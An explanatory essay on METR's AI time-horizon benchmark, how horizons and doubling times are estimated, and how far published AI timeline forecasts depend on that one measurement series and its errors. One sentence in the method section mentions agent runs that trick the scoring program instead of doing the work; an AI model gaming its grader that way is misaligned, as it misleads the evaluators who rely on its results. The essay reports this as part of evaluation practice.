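# The danger of AI forecasts that rest on a single measurement series

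## How a series of measurements becomes a forecast date

Many forecasts of when AI systems will automate software engineering, or AI research itself, rest on one graph, first published in March 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research group. The graph plots AI systems' release dates against the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the points fall close to a rising straight line. A forecaster can therefore choose a task length that seems important, extend the line to that length, and take the corresponding date as the forecast.

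METR's graph has been influential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that a writer on AI safety compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide. They also point out that the comparisons fail because those two curves track physical quantities, while a point on METR's graph is an estimate from a statistical model and depends on choices about tasks, people and scoring.

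### Building a time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. That percentage means little outside its own benchmark, since 60% on one set of programming problems may be much harder to reach than 60% on another. Once systems solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark also no longer separates strong systems from stronger ones, which researchers call saturation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on the method, uses human working time as its scale so that it can cover both GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, and the coding agents of 2025.

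METR's suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks that take from one minute to thirty hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, were machine learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading simulator thirty times faster. A program scores every task. Each task also has to be one coherent piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its current measurements, counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

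METR then contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. For the 2025 paper, they made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a length of two hours, rather than the two and a half of an ordinary average. If nobody attempted a task or too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate or a similar substitute. It did this for 21 tasks in the original suite and, according to Nguyen and Fithian, for 29% of the tasks in the 228-task suite that followed.

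The people who set these times start each task without prior context, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the code.

METR then builds an AI agent by combining a model with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and passes the results of its actions back to it. After adjusting the agent on a small set of practice tasks, METR runs it on each task in the full suite several times (eight in the 2025 paper, six now). Each run counts as a success or a failure, and if a task has a graded score, METR sets a cut-off that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. The time the AI takes doesn't affect the result, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks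 they complete. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can work alone for twelve hours, though people often read it that way.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues describe the fall with a logistic curve, the S-shaped function that statisticians use for probabilities. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

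Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each agent, $\beta$ and $h$. The value of $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with task length. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

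Those two horizons together determine the steepness. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, $\beta$ is about 0.6, and an agent succeeds on about 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and on about 23% of tasks four times as long. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at any length. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

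Nguyen and Fithian give the general definition of a horizon. For a given population of tasks, let $p_j(t)$ be the probability that system $j$ solves a task that takes a human time $t$. The system's horizon at success rate $q$ is $p_j^{-1}(q)$, the human time at which that probability equals $q$. The horizon depends on the population of tasks, so a system would have a different horizon on tax returns than on METR's software tasks. It also depends on which humans are timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

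### From horizons to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which was 207 days, or about seven months. The end points alone give nearly the same answer. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years, or about one every six months.

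Nguyen and Fithian stress that the release date plays no part in estimating a horizon, so the exponential pattern comes from the data, not from the method. METR also tried a straight line on the ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and both fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse. Using an 80% success rate instead of 50% hardly changes the slope, with the 80% horizons doubling every 204 days.

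Early in 2026 METR replaced the original suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which made 228 in all, and it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also moved its runs to different software. Then it estimated 14 systems afresh. The published doubling times now depend on both the suite and the year in which the fit begins:

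| Task suite | Systems released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (170 tasks), as first published | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 166–240 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 1.0, with later systems added | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days | METR |
| 1.1 (228 tasks), with 1.0 values for the oldest systems | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | none given | METR |
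| 1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days | METR |
| 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days | METR |
| 1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | none given | METR |
| 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | none given | METR |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of period. On either suite, the line is steeper if it starts later, which suggests that growth has sped up. The rest comes from the tasks. For systems released since 2023, changing the suite cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A little of the change may come from the sets of systems, which overlap but aren't identical. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. Over the whole period, both suites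 give a doubling time of 196 days, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both lines pass near the same three old points at the far left, where points affect the slope most.

A doubling time is therefore incomplete without the task suite and the period it was measured over, and the press often omits both. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives four months as the original plot's result. The headline figure in the 2025 paper was seven months, and four months is close to the rate since 2023 on the later suite.

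By spring 2026 the best systems were also near the limit of what that suite could measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the next revision in November, which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

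### The date formula

Suppose the horizon is $H_0$ now and doubles every $D$ months. After $m$ months it will be $H_0 \times 2^{m/D}$. The forecaster chooses a threshold $T$, the horizon at which the event in question is supposed to happen, and solves for the $m$ that makes the two equal:

$$\text{date} = \text{today} + D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{H_0}\right)$$

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the present horizon from the threshold, and $D$ turns doublings into months.

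For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. To reach a threshold of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the horizon must grow by a factor of 2,000/12, or about 167. That requires 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167 ≈ 7.4), which take about 30 months if the doubling time is four months. Counting from February 2026, the forecast date is the summer of 2028.

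"Today" in the formula must be the date the present horizon applies to. A forecaster who entered the same 12 hours in December 2026 would get a date in 2029, only because the starting value was ten months old.

A forecaster must also choose whether to start from the newest system or from the fitted line, and the two can give different dates. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to 167 hours, a working month, and their central estimate was mid-2029. Starting the formula from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, with their doubling time of 207 days, gives December 2028. The forecast from the line should be later, because o3 lay above the long-run line and a forecast that starts lower has further to go.

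*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents change the economics of the software industry, fits a line to the logarithm of METR's horizons and extends it to a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). It presents the resulting dates as what follows if the trend continues, not as a forecast that AI will replace software products. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, instead started with a date and calculated the horizon. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. A little less than two doublings a year would have put it somewhat below 20 hours by December, but she raised her median guess to 24 because recent growth might be faster than the long-run rate. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Her arithmetic was correct, but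 she had been unsure from the start which growth rate to use.

METR provides two of the three quantities in the formula, the present horizon and the doubling time. The threshold is the forecaster's own judgement. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, which is a sensible reason but not a measurement of AI. The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that METR's tasks can stand in for the work that the forecast is about. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to those two assumptions, but their statistical interval, which is about two years wide, doesn't account for either.

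### One series and its errors

The dozens of points on the graph form one measurement series because they all come from the same measuring programme, with shared tasks, human reference times, scoring and statistical method. For some purposes, it is still right to count each point as a separate piece of evidence. A new version of the suite continues the same series. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR carried over 155 from the original 170, some of them revised, and the people who timed them, the kind of scoring and the curve stayed much the same.

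How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Write the measured horizon of system $i$, in doublings, as

$$\log_2 \hat H_i = \log_2 H_i + b + e_i$$

where $H_i$ is the true horizon. The term $e_i$ is random error. It differs from system to system and is as likely to be too high as too low; luck in a handful of runs is an example. The term $b$ is shared error, which affects all the systems in the same direction. With $n$ systems, the random part of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If each horizon is typically off by one doubling, sixteen systems bring the error of their average down to a quarter of a doubling. A shared error of one doubling is still one doubling after sixteen systems, or sixteen hundred.

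Whether new data share an existing error depends on what kind of data one collects. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI systems, given how long they take people, every horizon would come out too high, including those of another twenty systems tested on the same tasks. Adding tasks would help. When METR doubled its stock of long tasks, the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But if the error came from how METR times people, new tasks timed the same way would have the same error. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve-fitting that limits extreme values. Extra systems or tasks would not have averaged out the mistake's effect on the measurements, because all of them went through the same analysis.

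An error range reflects only the sources of uncertainty that the analyst varied to produce it. *The Customer Is the Builder* draws new random samples of AI systems 10,000 times and reports the spread of the resulting dates. It states that this spread reflects variation across systems and leaves out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. METR's own intervals come from resampling task families, tasks and runs, so they include the uncertainty in the task sample, but they leave out uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans.

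The best defence of the series is that a constant shared error does not change the slope. If every human time were twice what it should be, every horizon would double and the line would move up by the same amount throughout, but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues make this argument, saying they trust the slope more than any single horizon. A reanalysis from late November 2026 supports them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

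The defence covers only errors that stay constant, however. Newer systems get their horizons mostly from longer tasks, so an error that grows with task length also grows with release date and changes the slope of the trend line. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the published data can't rule out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, the newest systems would look weaker than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. If experts instead guessed too high for long tasks that nobody has timed, progress would look faster than it is. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.

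## How far AI forecasts depend on one series

An error in METR's series can distort a forecast only if the forecast depends on the series. Forecasters usually list their evidence, but a list doesn't show how much each item affected the predicted date. A better guide is what they changed when new measurements came in, and what date they would have given without those measurements.

### METR's share of the public record

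Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, counted the sources of the public numbers on AI progress. Costa originally planned to forecast AI milestones from training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a system. That failed because only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, so Costa audited the records instead.

The audit covers public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa selected 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed and 35 with weights that anyone can download, and logged 144 dated events: 62 releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others, such as field experiments and benchmark corrections. Excluding releases and notes on method, 71 events report a quantity. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of these (73%), and the other 19 came from 15 sources. Only six of the 71 came from peer-reviewed publications.

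Costa summarises this with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to describe how far a few firms dominate a market. If $s_i$ is the share of events from source $i$, the index is

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The concentration index would be 0.0625 for sixteen equal sources and 1 for a single source. For Costa's record it is 0.542, and nearly all of that comes from METR's share of 0.732 (0.732² ≈ 0.536). About 1.85 equally large sources would produce the same concentration (1/0.542 ≈ 1.85). The index is calculated only from the shares, so it doesn't reflect whether different sources make related errors.

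The count probably overstates METR's share somewhat, because it counts each system twice. Costa has 52 results for 26 systems, a 50% and an 80% horizon for each, and both horizons come from the same fitted curve. If each system counted once, METR would have 26 of 45 events, or 58%, and the record would be equivalent to about 2.9 equal sources.

How Costa chose the sample matters more. Costa picked the systems by hand, partly for a planned comparison of compute with time horizons, so METR's results were bound to be plentiful. Costa calls the set an audit sample, not a census, lists four systems known to be missing, and notes that companies' private evaluations may be much denser than the public record. The 73% therefore describes only this record and can't be used as an estimate of METR's share of all AI measurements. But Costa also points out that 52 results from one collection of tasks and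 one scoring process are not 52 independent replications, which is true however the sample is chosen.

The audit also counts results without regard to how much weight anyone puts on them. For that, one has to look at the forecasts.

### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

The AI Futures Project is the easiest forecasting group to check, because it publishes its inputs and explains its revisions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, provided the calculation behind the scenario's first big milestone, the superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

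The AI 2027 timelines forecast used two methods, one of which extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It started from a doubling time of 4.5 months and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, also guessed how long the horizon would have to be for an AI to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland's median guess was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

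The other method also relies on METR's work. It estimated when AI systems would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, and then added time for each gap between those problems and real work at an AI company. The largest gap in both authors' estimates, at 16 to 18 months, was the time needed to reach a longer horizon, which they calculated from a doubling time. The trend method gave both authors a median of 2027, while the gaps method gave Jurkovic 2027 and Lifland 2028. This agreement is weak corroboration because the two methods share so much input.

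The forecasts gave different years even though they shared an input. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own estimates into the gaps method and got 2032.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with one simulation. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The modellers extend METR's trend to a threshold time horizon and take the effective compute at that point as the amount an Automated Coder needs. The rest of the model calculates when a company will reach that amount, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with AI research.

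With Lifland's median parameters, the new model moved the forecast for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from AI's help with research, roughly one to slower growth in compute and labour, and another to the compute that experiments need. The last year came from revised parameters. Measured 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected, which accounts for 0.6 of that year, so new data from the series explain about seven months of the five-year change.

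The assumed shape of the trend mattered just as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, had a median of late 2029 and preferred a trend in which each doubling takes less time than the last. When he made the doubling time constant and changed nothing else, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved to 2034. A constant doubling time of four months, close to the recent rate, gave 2030. So even when a forecast depends heavily on METR's series, its date can depend mostly on modelling choices that the series doesn't determine.

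### Revisions after Claude Opus 4.6

METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to several forecast revisions in early 2026. Anthropic had released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was less than half as long.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. By 5 March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours, if METR could measure it at all. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months takes about three doublings, at 3.3 months each. That is between METR's doubling times since 2023 (4.3 months) and since 2024 (2.9 months), so the new guess needed no acceleration beyond what the series already showed.

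Still, she relied on more than the new number. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she said she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She looked instead at the suite's 19 software tasks with estimated lengths over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. She also cited work outside the suite, where agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

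Her January forecast covered more than METR's series. She predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. She also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $110 billion, and gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automatic by the end of 2026.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Several of the reasons came directly from METR's series. The forecasters switched to Time Horizon 1.1, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland).

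Other reasons for the update did not involve time horizons. Annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whom the forecasters respect still expected automated AI research even sooner than the forecasters did, although the forecasters gave this little weight. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which the update also used, had found that the 2027 scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028.

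Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It is harder to tell whether this change depended on METR's series, since the threshold is his own judgement but METR's result may have been part of what impressed him.

The update doesn't divide the shift among these causes, but the date formula gives a rough idea. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a fifth of its 50% horizon, or 2.4 hours, and a year is 2,000 working hours, reaching a three-year horizon takes 11.3 doublings, which is 62 months at the old rate and 45 at the new one. Cutting the threshold to one year removes 1.6 doublings and reduces the wait to 39 months. Of the 23-month reduction, 17 months come from the doubling time and 6 from the threshold. Changing the threshold first makes the split about 15 and 9. These figures are only a guide, because Kokotajlo's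 median moved by about 18 months and his model is more complicated than the formula. They suggest that the new doubling time accounted for roughly two thirds of the change.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) explains another forecaster's revision with a similar mix of evidence. It cites doubling times of roughly 3.5 months for METR's 50% horizon during 2025, and a run of models that beat the author's expectations on benchmarks and other evidence.

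### The revision of November 2026

The next large change in the forecasts also came from METR, but not from its time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company reaches this milestone, which is more demanding than the Automated Coder, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

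Lifland and colleagues had many reasons, but they call METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the "single biggest source". METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

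Outsiders can check little of the evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a forecaster who changes a date because of the report has to trust METR's interpretation.

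Many did change their dates. The day after the report, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her post and published their own revision four days later. In between, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had moved many people towards shorter timelines (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors). Several experts' forecasts thus moved in the same direction that week, mostly because of one document.

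### A removal test

One way to measure this kind of dependence is to delete the series, rerun the forecast and see how far the date moves. Let $E$ be all the evidence a forecaster uses, $S$ the series, and $M$ the median date that the forecaster's method gives. The result of the test is

$$\Delta = M(E \text{ without } S) - M(E)$$

The deletion has to include everything derived from the series. A forecaster who removes METR's doubling time must also remove a threshold of "one year of human work at 80% reliability", because that threshold has a meaning only on METR's scale. If the method then gives no date, the forecaster has to use the next best method, and $\Delta$ is the difference between its date and the original one. The width of the forecast also matters, because losing good evidence may make the forecaster less certain without moving the median.

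A large $\Delta$ shows that a forecast depends on the series, not that it is wrong. A small $\Delta$ may mean that the forecaster gave the series little weight, that other evidence points to the same date, or that the other evidence comes indirectly from the series. A prediction market is an example of the last case. Nobody feeds METR's horizons into the market, but the traders have probably seen the graph, and there is no way to rerun the market with traders who haven't.

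Surveys and compute-based models are more clearly independent of METR's series. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. METR published its graph more than a year later, so removing the series would not change these dates. Compute-based models estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, often by comparison with the brain, and then project when developers will have it. GATE, a model of this type from Epoch AI, gives 2034. Another method is to extrapolate AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy, which the AI Futures Project calculated would happen around the end of 2031.

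| Forecast | Event | Role of METR's horizons | Median with them | Median without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Jurkovic, trend method, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Starting point, doubling time and unit of the threshold | 2027 | None |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), December 2025 | Automated Coder | Set the compute required | Late 2029 | None from the model as built |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest measured horizon at the end of 2026 | The quantity forecast | 24 hours | None |
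| Revenue trend | AI revenue of $100 trillion a year | None | End of 2031 | End of 2031 |
| GATE | Human-level AI | None | 2034 | 2034 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | AI better than humans at every task | None | 2047 | 2047 |

The entries marked "none" exaggerate the dependence, because forecasters who lose one method usually have another. The views behind *AI 2027* were formed, and most of the scenario was written, before METR published its graph, so losing the series would have removed a published argument for the date more than it would have changed the date. The December model also works without its main input. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the compute requirement, and Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from each.

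METR's time horizons had little direct part in the November forecast, but removing the Anthropic assessment would affect it more. Lifland and colleagues would lose their model-based estimate of February 2027 and a simpler extrapolation to July or September. They would still have a trend in self-reported productivity, which gives mid-2028, and a trend in Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research is automated, which gives late 2027. The forecast date would move by a few months to a year and a half. It might move further, since they assembled this set of methods after reading the report.

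Passing the test does not show that a forecast is accurate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, that changing how a survey frames its question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 median was also 13 years earlier than the median from a similar survey a year before. A forecaster who replaced METR's series with surveys would swap one source of error for another, possibly a worse one. The forecasts in the table also concern different events. An AI system could replace a company's programmers long before machines outperform people at everything, so the gap between 2029 and 2047 is not entirely due to disagreement.

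A forecast can give an early date for human-level AI without relying on METR's series. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which is based on compute, originally gave 2040. The AI Futures Project found that with newer data on compute and algorithms, the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Why forecasters rely on it

The forecasters who use METR's series most openly acknowledge its weaknesses. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he was "quite nervous about relying so much on the METR horizon trend", and in the same passage he called it the best single source of evidence available. The April update repeats the judgement for coding automation in particular.

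The AI Futures Project and Cotra defend relying on METR's benchmark mostly by comparing it with the alternatives. The project says that experts disagree widely and that most seem not to have thought much about forecasting. Revenue trends change often, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI. Comparisons with the brain made sense when there was little else to go on, but by 2025 it was possible to measure what AI systems can do. The project considers METR's benchmark the best one for extrapolating to very capable systems. As a rule of thumb, it expects a trend to last about as long as it already has, so it thinks METR's trend can be extrapolated for a few years but not thirty. Cotra adds that METR's software tasks are among the hardest and best made, and that measuring them by how long they take humans makes the results easy to understand.

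*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critical essay from 2025, disputes that the series is good enough for this purpose. It calls horizon length the main input to the *AI 2027* timelines forecast and argues that success on simple tasks with known solutions tells us little about when AI systems will be able to do transformative research. It compares the extrapolation to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. A reader replied in the comments that the trend doesn't need a theory behind it. The reader pointed out that language models get better at predicting text in a very regular way as they grow, and that researchers relied on this without knowing from first principles why it should carry over to useful abilities. This is a fair defence of extending the line to longer software tasks, but it is weaker support for extending it to automated research, because METR has observed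 the regularity only in the tasks it measures.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls METR's series "maybe the most-watched graph in AI", but treats it as one of seven pieces of evidence about 2026. If he could look at only one number, he would choose the ECI. He also warns that coding is only part of AI research, and that it accounts for a shrinking share of the time of people at AI companies as AI takes it over.

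Kokotajlo would have preferred to extend a different trend as well, that of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. He found it easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder implies than how long its horizon must be. But establishing the trend would have required a good study every six months for several years, which nobody had done. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks would become too expensive to build and to time people on. Forecasters would then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing at a steady rate or had begun to accelerate, which made a difference of five years in his own model.

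## Errors that every point in the series shares

An error in METR's time horizons does more damage to a forecast if it affects new systems differently from old ones. Suppose the measured horizon $\hat H$ depends on the true horizon $H$ like this:

$$\log_2 \hat H = b + c\,\log_2 H$$

If $c$ is 1, every horizon is wrong by the same factor, $2^b$, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If $c$ is anything else, the error grows or shrinks along the graph, and a true doubling time of $D$ months is measured as $D/c$. With $c = 1.1$, for example, a true doubling time of five months is measured as about four and a half.

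Few real errors affect every point in the same way, and some affect only the newest systems. METR's own staff have documented many of them. Thomas Kwa (2026), a main author on the 2025 paper, listed the method's limits in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. Two months later, Alexander Barry (2026) reanalysed the data in a dozen ways in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

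### The choice of tasks

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any decision about the analysis. The 228 tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks and have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours. There may be only a handful at any given length, so their topics make a big difference to the results.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had the longest horizon in the original version of METR's paper, at 59 minutes. Yet *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that it solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. Its horizon was below an hour because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. There were only six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about teaching the model to hack. The whole suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range the best systems moved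 through during 2025.

According to Barry, chance in which tasks are sampled often shifts a measured horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Some of this error cancels out when comparing systems, because they all attempt the same tasks, and Kwa notes that the error on a comparison is a bit smaller than the error on a single horizon. But some of it remains. Six unusually hard three-hour tasks, for example, lower the scores only of systems that could otherwise complete tasks of that length. The trend then looks too flat as systems' horizons approach three hours and too steep once they pass it.

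The newest systems are the most exposed to flaws in the task suite. Barry recalculated the time horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most horizons changed by 5–10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, five of which are in the current suite. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of them. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had failed every attempt at one of those three, and had succeeded in a quarter of its attempts at another and half at the third.

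### Human times

METR expresses every horizon in human working time, so an error in the human times carries over into the horizons. Some of METR's choices shift all the times together. If it used the arithmetic mean of several people's times instead of the geometric mean, the averages would rise by about 25%. Top engineers at AI companies would be faster than METR's contractors. METR also says its times are probably too long for experts, because the people it times start without context. These problems mostly affect the level of the horizons more than their growth rate, although nobody has shown that lacking context slows people by the same proportion on a ten-minute task as on a ten-hour one.

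Random error in the task times does not average out among the longest tasks in the suite. Barry compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For expert estimates, the factor is about four. If many tasks really take eight hours and the estimates scatter widely, the tasks labelled "20 hours" will mostly be ones that somebody overestimated. A system that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it has done. Only the newest systems solve tasks that long, so only their horizons are inflated.

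To estimate the size of this effect, Barry used a technique called simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX. One can't remove the noise from the human times, but one can add more. Barry created 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the curves, and described how the horizon changed:

$$\hat H(\lambda) = \hat H(0)\, e^{k\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already in the data. Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives a guess at the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6 the guess is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. For systems before Opus 4.5 the correction makes little difference.

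This extrapolation is shaky, as Barry says repeatedly. Adding as much noise as was already there sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, and Barry can't rule out any correction between zero and 60%. A cruder check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers recent horizons by only 10–15%.

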